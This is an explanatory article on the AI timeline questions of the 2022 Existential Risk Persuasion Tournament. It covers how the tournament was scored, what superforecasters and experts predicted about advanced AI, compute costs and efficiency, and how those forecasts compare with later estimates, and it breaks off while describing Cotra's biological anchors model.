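# AI timeline forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and how they resolved

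## How the tournament worked and what it asked about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, ran it from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the probability that artificial intelligence, nuclear war or other causes would kill a tenth of humanity, or end the species, by 2100. They also forecast dozens of nearer-term and more measurable outcomes, including the price of green hydrogen and the exam scores of language models. They debated their forecasts for four months and could change them until 31 October.

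Many of the AI questions concerned timelines: when AI systems would reach some stated level of ability, and how fast the computing power behind them would grow. The answers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the forecasts closed. Some of these questions now have answers. The XPT had 172 questions on all subjects, and 38 of them had known outcomes by the time of the first accuracy report, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...*

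The tournament grew out of a gap left by Tetlock's previous competitions, run as the Good Judgment Project. Those competitions had found volunteers who predicted political and economic events unusually well, and the best of them became known as "superforecasters". But their record came from questions that settle within about two years. Hadshar points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is little evidence on whether the skill extends to technical fields like AI, or to events decades away.

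Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* asking both short-term and long-term questions. A question that resolves the next year can be scored strictly but may have little bearing on extinction, while a question about extinction by 2100 matters enormously but can't be scored in time to act on the result. The short-term questions would serve as early-warning indicators, and the long-term ones would be scored indirectly. If the people who did best on the short-term questions also shared a view on the long-term ones, that would be some reason to lean towards their view.

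The institute also wanted to find out whether people who disagree about these risks can change each other's minds, hence the "persuasion" in the tournament's name. Karger gave a more practical motive in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that officials who debate AI policy already rely on guesses about how large the risks are, but rarely state them. He compared this with inflation. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about it since the 1960s, so people who disagree have a specific number to dispute.

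### Who took part

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Several of the institute's other posts give the reverse, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But one of those posts, by Hadshar, also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI-caused extinction, which would be impossible if there were only 80.

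The organisers advertised for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and who could give at least three hours a week for three or four months. They offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how active and accurate they were. Two analysts then independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history. When the two disagreed, a third rater decided after a group discussion.

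Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes three groups of experts in the tournament. Some specialised in the subject of the question, and others in a different risk, such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons or climate change. The third group studied existential risk in general. On an AI question, "domain experts" are therefore the AI specialists, while "all experts" also includes people such as biosecurity researchers and nuclear analysts. The distinction matters a good deal for timelines because there were so few AI specialists.

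The participants were not randomly sampled from their professions, and according to the institute's full report, the experts who signed up do not represent their fields. Readers who discussed the report under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out two differences between the groups. About 42% of the experts and about 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to do good using evidence and calculation and in which worry about AI is common. The experts were also more likely to drop out, with 51% leaving compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

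One reader also inferred from the dropout rates that the scientists who agreed to take part may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. Spending months on seemingly unpaid work about the far future is a familiar hobby for superforecasters but unusual for working scientists. This is conjecture, though the meetup figures offer some support. If it is right, a gap between "experts" and "superforecasters" in the XPT partly reflects differences between two social circles, as well as the difference between specialist knowledge and general forecasting skill.

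The dropouts are also a problem because a group's median can shift when half its members leave, even if nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

The institute ran a separate survey of college graduates, mostly in Britain and the United States, on some of the questions. The survey gives a rough picture of what educated people outside both groups thought, but the institute did not collect their reasons.

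### Four stages

Participants first entered forecasts individually, and the institute encouraged them to write down their reasoning. This gave the organisers a record of what people thought before teammates tried to change their minds.

In the second stage, the institute grouped participants into teams to discuss their individual forecasts and develop a team forecast. Each team also kept a wiki. According to Williams, it had to give the best argument for the team's median forecast, the reasoning behind lower and higher forecasts that the team still found plausible, and the main points of disagreement and uncertainty. Most of what is known about why forecasters expected AI to arrive early or late comes from these wikis. Because they summarize the views of whole teams, a lone dissenter's argument may get only a sentence or be left out.

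In the third stage, superforecasters and experts interacted and saw each other's arguments. In the fourth, participants made their final revisions. The institute measured persuasion by comparing the first forecasts with the final ones, although news between June and October could also have changed participants' forecasts.

The discussion was mostly in writing and, by a few participants' accounts, slow. One participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Replies often took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning was no longer fresh. The same participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth, and doubted that comment threads were adequate for this.

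### Paying for forecasts nobody can check

The institute rewarded accuracy directly on questions that settle by 2030. Scoring of this kind relies on what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The most common example for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Take a forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The expected penalty is

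*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and this is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Shading the answer up to sound bold, or down to sound sober, costs money on average.

The rule doesn't work for questions about 2050 or 2100, because forecasters would have to wait decades for the money. For questions about years after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closer their predictions were to those groups' actual forecasts, the higher they scored.

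To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose participants estimate the chance of some AI milestone by 2050. Five superforecasters answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, so their median is 20%. Five experts answer 20%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 90%, for a median of 45%. Two more participants, Ana and Ben, both put the chance at 15%.

- Ana predicts medians of 25% for the superforecasters and 40% for the experts, and misses each by 5 points.
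- Ben predicts 10% and 70%, and misses by 10 and 25 points.

If the penalty is the square of each miss, Ana's total is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 and Ben's is 0.10² + 0.25² = 0.0725. Ana wins, and the organisers can pay her this year. But the calculation doesn't use the 15% that she and Ben both believe. The method rewards predicting other people's judgments well, in the hope that this requires thinking hard about the question itself.

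Karger and colleagues give a game-theoretic argument for that hope. In their basic design, the organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other team's median forecast. If a team expects the other to study the evidence carefully, it can best predict the other's answer by studying the evidence carefully too. When both teams reason this way, neither gains by deviating, so honest effort is an equilibrium.

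Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, so careful forecasting isn't automatically the only winning strategy. If everyone expected everyone else to answer 50%, answering 50% would also win. Karger and colleagues therefore choose rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, in large part by keeping the teams apart. In the XPT, though, forecasters spent months in discussion with the people whose forecasts they were predicting, as the persuasion side of the project required. Their scores may therefore partly reflect how well they knew each other's views. Consistent with this, Hadshar reports that superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members talk a lot. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Whether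 people with high reciprocal scores also predict real events more accurately is a separate empirical question.

The institute also gave prizes for good written rationales. It aimed to reward arguments that were persuasive and made other people's forecasts more accurate, since a persuasive argument for a wrong number would do harm.

### The AI timeline questions

The table gives the main questions that bear on AI timelines. The numbers in brackets are the XPT's own.

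| Type | Question | When it settles | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and cost | Spending on compute in the largest AI experiment (46) | End of 2024, 2030 and 2050 | Dollars, as percentiles |
| Compute and cost | Lowest price of one GFLOPS, a billion operations per second, on a widely used processor (47) | End of 2024, 2030 and 2050 | 2021 dollars, as percentiles |
| Compute and cost | Improvement in training efficiency on ImageNet since AlexNet (48) | End of 2024 and 2030 | A multiple, as percentiles |
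| Benchmarks | Best AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | First outcomes known by 2025 | A score, as percentiles |
| Milestone dates | First AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | When it happens | A year, as percentiles |
| Milestone dates | First publicly known "advanced AI" (44) | When it happens | A year, as percentiles |
| Milestone dates | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (51) | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | A probability for each year |

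Compute means the arithmetic a computer performs to train a model. AlexNet is an image-recognition network from 2012 that became known for its results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Question 48 is about how much less compute a newer program needs to match an old result like AlexNet's. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has reading-comprehension questions on long texts.

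Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had built a model of when the computing power for transformative AI would become affordable. Questions 46 to 48 roughly correspond to some of the model's inputs, so a reader can run it with the superforecasters' answers. The output would not be the superforecasters' own opinion, because many of them would have rejected the model's other assumptions.

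The two broadest milestone questions resolve in different ways. The advanced AI question requires a single system to pass four tests, including a long adversarial conversation and an old Atari game. The Bostrom question depends only on whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his writing on superintelligent machines, affirms that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. A forecaster could without contradiction expect a system to pass the four tests years before Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.

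The XPT included a few economic questions that bear indirectly on AI timelines. They covered labour force participation in rich countries, the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, and whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Growth that fast would be hard to explain without something like very capable AI, but capable AI could arrive without producing such growth.

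"As percentiles" in the table means that a forecaster gave five values rather than one. Someone who answers a date question with 2040, 2050, 2065, 2090 and 2150 thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening by 2040, 25% by 2050, 50% by 2065, 75% by 2090 and 95% by 2150. The institute calculates a group's forecast by taking the median across forecasters at each percentile separately. The early and late ends of a group's published range are therefore separate medians, and the range may not match any individual's forecast.

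Few people answered these questions. On the risk of extinction from AI, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI specialists gave forecasts. For the date of advanced AI, Hadshar counts only 32 to 34 superforecasters, 9 AI specialists, and 23 or 24 experts of all kinds. The counts are ranges because some people answered only part of a question. On the Bostrom question, 27 to 32 superforecasters, 12 to 15 experts and 5 AI specialists gave forecasts. For each of the three compute and efficiency questions, 31 or 32 superforecasters responded, but so few AI specialists did that the institute did not analyse them separately.

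With only five specialists answering, one person can change the median a lot. If their answers were, hypothetically, 2%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 40%, the median would be 10%. Without the 4% answer, it would be 17.5%. The superforecaster medians are more stable, but they still come from little more than a third of the superforecasters in the tournament.

The institute has one larger sample on timelines, from a questionnaire that participants answered between November 2022 and February 2023. The respondents were 78 superforecasters and 58 or 59 experts, including 23 AI specialists. But they were not paid for accuracy and did not work in teams, the questionnaire used its own definition of AGI, and ChatGPT came out while people were filling it in. Most of the 23 specialists had not answered the tournament's own milestone questions, so a difference between the survey and tournament figures for "domain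 experts" does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

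## When the two groups expected advanced AI

Question 44 asked when developers would first train, test and make public a single AI system that meets four criteria. Hadshar gives them as follows:

1. The system can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test.
2. It is highly competent at answering questions across diverse fields of expertise.
3. It is highly competent at the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark made up of programming exercises.
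4. It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play or less.

In a Turing test, human judges converse with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges do their best to expose the machine, and the people do their best to show that they are human. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus had the same requirement. According to the copy in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, participants may send images and audio files as well as text.

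In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to find keys and avoid traps across many rooms, so a program that learns from its score gets very little feedback. The 100-hour limit rules out programs that need the equivalent of years of play to master the game.

Meeting all four criteria is much harder than meeting any one of them. Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion by a given year. If the criteria were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Progress on one skill tends to come with progress on the others, so the chance would be between 41% and 80%. It could be lower, though, because a single system has to combine the skills and somebody has to run the tests.

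The forecasts are partly about what researchers will choose to test. In the team write-ups that Hadshar quotes, one team expected AI to meet the question-answering and coding criteria first. It also worried that the question might never resolve if researchers tested their systems on a different game. Another team doubted that anyone would build a system for exactly these four skills. It thought they might appear together only as a by-product of a far more capable system, whose developers might not care about an old Atari game.

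The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The AI specialists' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. The median for all experts together was also 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097.

The superforecasters' median was 38 years after 2022, and the specialists' was 24. The gap is proportionally larger at the early end. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance by 2035, 13 years after 2022, while the specialists gave the same chance by 2029, 7 years after. Both ranges cover every year from 2035 to 2100, so a system that met the criteria in 2050 would not have surprised either group much. At the late end, some forecasters answered "never". One team explained that they put the chance of human extinction over so long a period above 5%, and extinction would end AI research.

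Specialist knowledge of AI may not explain the 14-year gap between the medians. The AI specialists gave the same median as the experts as a whole, more than half of whom specialised in something else. It is also unclear how much the specialists knew about machine learning. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote afterwards that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", in an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. The gap may have more to do with other differences between experts and superforecasters, including how many of them already belonged to social circles where people expected AGI soon.

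### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

On question 51, about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the groups' median probabilities were as follows.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Domain experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

The AI specialists' probability was nine times the superforecasters' for 2030, a little over twice for 2050, and less than a fifth higher for 2100. This ratio has to shrink as both probabilities approach 100%, so it is fairer to compare odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). The specialists' odds were about 9.8 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 3.3 times for 2050 and 2.3 times for 2100, so the two groups still came closer together over the century. In percentage points, the gap was widest for 2050, at 25.5 points.

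Most participants in both groups thought AGI would probably arrive this century, and they differed mainly over how soon. But the superforecasters gave a 25% chance that Bostrom would not have affirmed AGI's existence by 2100, about twice the specialists' 13%.

The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check the 2030 figures first, and they are the least reliable. The 9% comes from five specialists. The median among all experts was 3%, much closer to the superforecasters' 1%.

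*When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024), a TIME article, gave 2070 as the year by which the superforecasters saw a 50% chance of advanced AI. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 forecasts crosses 50% in about 2077, and a curve that rises faster at first would cross it earlier. The same straight-line method gives about 2055 for the AI specialists.

The specialists' 50% date for Bostrom's affirmation is about nine years later than their median date for a system that passes the four tests in question 44. For the superforecasters, the gap is about 17 years on the straight-line estimate, or 10 on Henshall's. Both groups apparently considered the four tests a lower bar than AGI. Only nine specialists answered one question and five the other, which is too few to conclude more than that.

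### AGI and economic growth by 2070

The postmortem survey of participants defined AGI and transformative AI (TAI) in economic terms. AGI meant any scenario in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI systems power a comparably profound transformation. TAI meant a year in which inflation-adjusted world GDP exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year.

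Comparing output with its previous high excludes recoveries from a slump. If world output fell from 100 to 80 and rebounded to 95 in a year, it would have grown by 19% that year, but it would need to exceed 115 to count as TAI. The world economy grows by about 3% in an ordinary year.

The survey asked about 2070, a year that neither tournament question used, but the tournament forecasts can still be compared with the survey answers. The median dates for advanced AI all fall before 2070, so each group's probability of advanced AI by then is above 50%. For the Bostrom question, the table's 2070 figures are linear interpolations between the forecasts for 2050 and 2100.

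| Event by 2070 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four tests | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI (estimate) | About 42% | About 62% | About 61% |
| AI can replace human labour, or a comparable change | 13% | 20% | 25% |
| World GDP exceeds 115% of its previous high | 3.8% | 15% | 16% |

Superforecasters' timelines can thus look short or very long depending on which row a reader quotes. A reader could quote 2060 to argue that superforecasters expect powerful AI within a working lifetime, or 3.8% to argue that they consider it far-fetched.

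The rows do not come from exactly the same people, since at most 31 of the survey's 78 superforecasters had answered the Bostrom question. The tournament forecasts of those who answered both were 1% for 2030, 21% for 2050 and 74.9% for 2100, nearly the same as the whole group's. So the drop from about 42% to 13% doesn't come from survey respondents having been unusually sceptical about Bostrom's affirmation. But the other superforecasters in the survey might have answered the Bostrom question differently. The last two rows are easier to compare because the same 78 superforecasters answered both.

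Another complication is that ChatGPT was released partway through the survey, and Hadshar's figures pool the answers from before and after the release. But the release is unlikely to explain why the survey answers about AGI are far lower than the earlier Bostrom forecasts, since an impressive chatbot would probably have raised people's forecasts.

The two groups also disagreed more about growth than about AGI. The AI specialists' median probability of AGI by 2070 was about one and a half times the superforecasters', while their median for TAI was about four times as high. Dividing a group's TAI median by its AGI median does not give a proper conditional probability, since the median forecaster may differ between the two questions. Still, the numbers suggest that many superforecasters doubted AI would speed up the economy that much even if it could replace human workers. This fits McCluskey's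 recollection that sceptics pointed to earlier technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for GDP growth than people had predicted.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Survey participants also estimated the probability that world GDP would pass the same 115% threshold by 2100. These estimates should have been at least as high as those for 2070, because the later deadline allows thirty more years, but they were lower. The superforecasters' median was 3.75% for 2070 (rounded to 3.8% above) and 3% for 2100. The gap was larger for the experts, who gave 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100 overall, while the AI specialists among them gave 15% and 5%.

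If the same people answered both questions, as the equal numbers of respondents suggest, this could happen only if at least one of them contradicted themselves. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so a coherent person's probability for 2070 is no higher than their probability for 2100.

The group's median probability was higher for 2070 than for 2100, so some individuals must have given a higher probability for the earlier deadline. If nobody had, replacing each person's 2100 forecast with their 2070 forecast would have left every number the same or lower, and the median could not have risen.

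The medians show only that at least one of the 23 AI specialists did this. The median of 23 answers is the 12th in order, so at least 12 specialists gave 15% or more for 2070, and at least 12 gave 5% or less for 2100. Those two groups add up to 24, so they must overlap. The true number may be much higher, but outsiders can't determine it because the data files listed in *xpt-lib*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public archive of the tournament's data and code, cover the tournament forecasts and the public surveys but not the postmortem survey.

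The most likely explanation is that one question presented the threshold as a definition of transformative AI, while the other asked only about GDP. People who thought transformative AI was fairly likely may have answered the first question using their own idea of it and paid less attention to the 115% threshold. Reading the first question as requiring AI to cause the growth would not explain the difference, because that would make the event narrower and its probability should then be lower still.

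In the tournament, where participants had money at stake and more time, the superforecasters had given the growth question 2.75% for 2100. They gave it 3% in the survey, so their view on growth looks fairly stable. The experts' view does not look stable, since their median was 19% in the tournament and 10% in the survey, though the survey had many more respondents.

The survey also asked participants how far they agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters and about 61% of experts agreed or strongly agreed. But only about 26% of superforecasters and about 36% of experts had put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more.

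The two extra years can explain little of this. At least roughly 9 of the 78 superforecasters and 15 of the 59 experts agreed with the statement while giving AGI by 2070 less than a 50% chance. This inconsistency is milder than the one about growth, because someone can tick "agree" without having a probability in mind, or with a looser idea of AGI than full substitution for human labour.

Superforecasters' views varied widely. Half of them gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 13% or less, while a quarter gave it at least 50%. The 13% median therefore doesn't reflect the views of that quarter, whose timelines were close to those of the more optimistic experts.

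For these reasons, a difference of a few points between two of the survey's medians may only reflect how people read the questions. The ordering of the groups is more reliable, because the superforecasters gave the later date or the lower probability on all of these timeline questions.

### What the wording changes

Some of the spread between the four rows for 2070 is reasonable because the events differ. A system could pass the four tests in a laboratory but be too expensive to replace workers. AI could also replace workers without producing 15% growth if regulation, energy shortages or slow adoption held the economy back.

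The forecasts on the Bostrom question are harder to explain. For Bostrom to affirm AGI, he must believe it exists and say so publicly. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the obstacles. Requiring a public statement should lower the probability, yet participants thought his affirmation much more likely than AGI as the survey defined it. They probably expected him to apply a looser standard than complete substitution for human labour. They must also have treated the question as one about AI rather than his lifespan, since he was born in 1973 and they gave him a 75% to 87% chance of affirming AGI by 2100.

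A forecast on this kind of question depends on both how the technology will develop and what someone will be willing to call AGI. The institute has since tried relying on more people's judgment. In a later panel study, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel's members agree that it exists.

Wording also has large effects outside this tournament. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a late 2023 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see what could justify a difference of 69 years. The gap between superforecasters and experts on question 44 was much smaller,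 at 14 years.

### Other forecasts of the time

Metaculus offers the closest comparison, because question 44 borrowed from its criteria. The site had a "weak AGI" question, whose requirements were easier than the XPT's, and a "strong AGI" question, whose requirements were harder. On 31 October 2022, the day the XPT forecasts closed, Metaculus gave a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2028 and a 50% chance of strong AGI by 2040. A forecaster who agreed with Metaculus should have put the XPT's advanced AI between those years. The superforecasters' median was at least 20 years later than any date in that range. Even the AI specialists, at 2046, expected the XPT's advanced AI later than Metaculus expected strong AGI, which had harder requirements.

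One team of forecasters wrote that its question was easier to satisfy than Metaculus's strong AGI question, which then had a median of 2043, so Metaculus would presumably give an earlier date for it. The team still thought that the Metaculus community underestimated how hard it is for one system to do several difficult things. Another team cited an argument that Metaculus was generally too optimistic about technology. One team also reported that the Metaculus AGI forecast had moved 15 years earlier within months as new language and image models appeared.

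AI researchers were in effect forecasting faster progress than the superforecasters. In a 2022 survey, Henshall reports, they gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The superforecasters' median for question 44 was also 2060, but that question only required AI to pass four tests, which is a far lower bar. When the same survey ran again in 2023, the researchers' date moved to 2047.

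The XPT superforecasters' forecasts contrast most sharply with those of Samotsvety (2023), another group of skilled generalists whose track record also comes mostly from short-range questions. Eight members gave forecasts when the team met on 21 January 2023 to update its AGI timelines. On average, they put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The lowest forecast for 2030 was 20%. The XPT superforecasters had given 1% for Bostrom's affirmation by 2030 and 5% for the four tests by 2035.

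Samotsvety used its own definition of AGI: a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general and specialist knowledge, who could also consult experts. To pass, the system had to convince at least half of the judges that it was more human than at least a third of the human contestants. The group told its members to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter. The test is demanding, but the definition has no other requirements, such as playing an Atari game or getting a philosopher's agreement.

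Differing definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1% and 31%. Self-selection and timing may also have contributed. Samotsvety members chose whether to take part, and the group acknowledged that those who found AI important may have been more likely to do so. They also answered after ChatGPT's release, and said that using the newest systems was one reason they had changed their minds. In its previous published forecast, the group had given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. By January, its members gave almost the same chance for 2030, although Samotsvety described the old numbers as only "a bit lower".

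On the Bostrom question, the difference mostly disappears by 2100, with Samotsvety at 81% and the XPT superforecasters at 75%. Forecasters with good records on short-range questions evidently did not necessarily expect long timelines. Samotsvety's members said their forecasts changed partly because they relied less on statistical rules of thumb, such as estimating the chance of a breakthrough from how long people have tried without success, and more on thinking through AI progress year by year.

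## Forecasts of compute, cost and efficiency against what happened

Four of the XPT's questions were about the inputs to AI progress: the computation used in the largest training run (question 45), spending on the largest experiment (46), the price of processing power (47) and training efficiency on ImageNet (48).

The size of a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from a run of the same size. Models of AI timelines combine these quantities to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, so a mistake about any of them can shift the estimate by decades.

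### Forecasts of spending

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a 90% range from $10 million to $70 million. The median among all experts was $60 million. For 2030, the superforecasters' median was about $100 million and their 95th percentile was $250 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the longer-run forecasts as a doubling time. It took the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 and worked out how often spending would have to double to get from one to the other. The answer was 8.4 years, or growth of about 9% a year. In the 26 years from 2024 to 2050, spending would double 26/8.4 ≈ 3.1 times:

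$35 million × 2^3.1 ≈ $300 million

This matches the superforecasters' 2050 median, but only because the institute derived the doubling time from that median. The 2030 forecast is a better check, since the calculation doesn't use it. With a doubling time of 8.4 years, spending would be about $57 million in 2030, well below the superforecasters' forecast of $100 million. Their medians imply that spending would double about every four years until 2030 and about every twelve and a half years after that. They expected growth to slow sharply, partly because they thought companies would cut costs and developers would run short of training data.

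The same arithmetic gives a 90% range for 2050 of roughly $50 million to $1 billion. The superforecasters therefore gave about a 5% chance that anyone would spend more than $1 billion on a single run by then. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model projected a run of that size in 2025.

Spending had been growing much faster than this. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute cost of final training runs roughly tripled each year from 2009 to 2022 (0.49 orders of magnitude a year). In its timelines model, Epoch assumes slower growth of between 34% and 91% a year. At 34%, a $35 million run in 2024 becomes a $70 billion run in 2050. At 91%, the 2050 run would cost several times the output of the world economy, so growth that fast has to stop well before then. The superforecasters had good reason to expect a slowdown, but they expected it almost immediately.

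### What the largest runs cost

The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was probably already too low when they submitted it. In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI spent $50 million training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. A related estimate is $43 million. Forecasters could not have looked this up, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

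Later estimates are higher. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 estimates that GPT-4 cost about $79 million, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B about $170 million and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra about $192 million. The last two are well above the top of the superforecasters' range for 2024 and above their median for 2030. If spending followed the superforecasters' medians, it would reach $192 million in about 2042.

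The size of the forecast's error depends on how cost is measured. The AI Index figures are based on the cost of renting the computers. Epoch researchers have also estimated amortised costs, which count only the share of the hardware's purchase price used up during the run. By that method, GPT-4 cost about $40 million and Gemini Ultra about $30 million, both close to the $35 million forecast. But both models date from before 2024, and the same researchers found that the amortised cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Two more years of such growth would turn $40 million into about $230 million. The superforecasters' median was probably too low by either method, though perhaps by less when costs are amortised.

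Question 46 is hard to resolve because AI companies such as OpenAI and Google do not disclose exactly what they spend on training, as Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. The question also covers models that companies never release, and Cotra guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times the size of the largest public one. Under the rules, a panel of experts settles the question if no authoritative source exists, but the panel would have to rely on estimates like Epoch's.

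The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from three benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad that participants had underestimated AI progress. The evidence on spending, prices and efficiency comes mostly from Epoch's estimates, not from official resolutions.

Cotra's near-term spending forecasts don't look very accurate either. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. One XPT team put the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, at only $4.6 million. The $192 million estimate for Gemini Ultra is about 5.5 times the superforecasters' $35 million forecast. Cotra's $1 billion forecast, which was for a year later, is about 5.2 times the Gemini Ultra estimate. She had become a little more doubtful about a billion-dollar run by 2025 when technology shares fell in 2022.

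### The price of computation

Question 47 was about the price of one GFLOPS, the capacity to perform a billion operations per second. Timelines models require the number of operations a dollar buys, which also depends on how long the processor runs. If a chip costs 3 cents per GFLOPS and runs at full speed for two years, or about 63 million seconds, those 3 cents buy 6.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, so a dollar buys about 2.1 × 10¹⁸. If the chip is idle half the time, a dollar buys half as many.

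After this conversion, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, with a range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Epoch estimated that the best processor available by 2023 already delivered 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times the median and nearly three times the optimistic end of the range. The superforecasters also expected prices to halve only every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. At that pace, hardware would not match Epoch's 2023 figure until about 2035.

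Much of this error came from mistakes about what compute already cost. Hadshar quotes a team summary in which five of eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many of them had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article mentioned in the question's description. The article did not list recent processors, so they predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Even after an update, it left out Nvidia's AI chips, such as the H100. The team concluded in its write-up that its forecast was faulty for every date.

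Some of the gap between the superforecasters and Cotra arises because the question was about a chip's retail price on release, whereas Cotra assumed that large companies pay a third to a half of that. Her revised figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar for 2025 was about 5.4 times the superforecasters' figure for 2024. After adjusting for the discount, her figure would still be 1.8 to 2.7 times theirs.

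Their long-run forecasts also measured slightly different things. Cotra expected prices to halve every 2.5 years, partly because chip designers could make savings specific to machine learning, for example by moving less data to and from memory or using less precise arithmetic. Question 47 did not count such savings. For prices several decades out, though, they mainly disagreed about whether new technologies such as optical computing would make processing much cheaper.

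### Efficiency on ImageNet

Question 48 used a measurement that OpenAI published in 2020. Two of its researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, retrained a series of image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet's 2012 performance. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Across the series, the required computation halved about every 16 months.

One XPT team extended this trend from 2020. A 44-fold gain in seven years implies a gain of 44^(4/7) ≈ 8.7 in four years, so networks would be about 382 times as efficient as AlexNet by 2024 and 9,768 times as efficient by 2030. The median superforecaster expected slower progress, with the computation needed halving every 1.6 years (about 19 months) between 2024 and 2030.

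In December 2022, shortly after the tournament closed, Epoch researchers estimated that the computation needed for image recognition had been halving every nine months. That is about twice as fast as the superforecasters expected for the rest of the decade, and much faster than OpenAI's measurement, the obvious starting point for a forecaster in mid-2022.

A better estimate of past progress doesn't settle the question, though, because the answer depends on OpenAI's leaderboard, which had last been updated in May 2019. One team checked the page for submitting new results and found none. It also noticed another public list with newer networks that used far less computation than EfficientNet, but it was unclear whether that list was a good guide to the computation needed for training. If nobody submits such networks to the leaderboard, the official figure stays at 44 even if the technology improves.

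Some of the lowest forecasts allowed for long periods in which nobody worked on the problem or the table did not change, so they partly predict whether researchers would keep entering a particular contest. The institute still had to use question 48 to measure general algorithmic progress because the XPT had no closer question.

### Putting the forecasts into Cotra's model

In Cotra's model, known as the biological anchors model, transformative AI means AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The calculation has four steps:

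1. Estimate how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The answer is a probability distribution over a huge range of values.
2. Project the most that anyone would spend on a training run in each future year.
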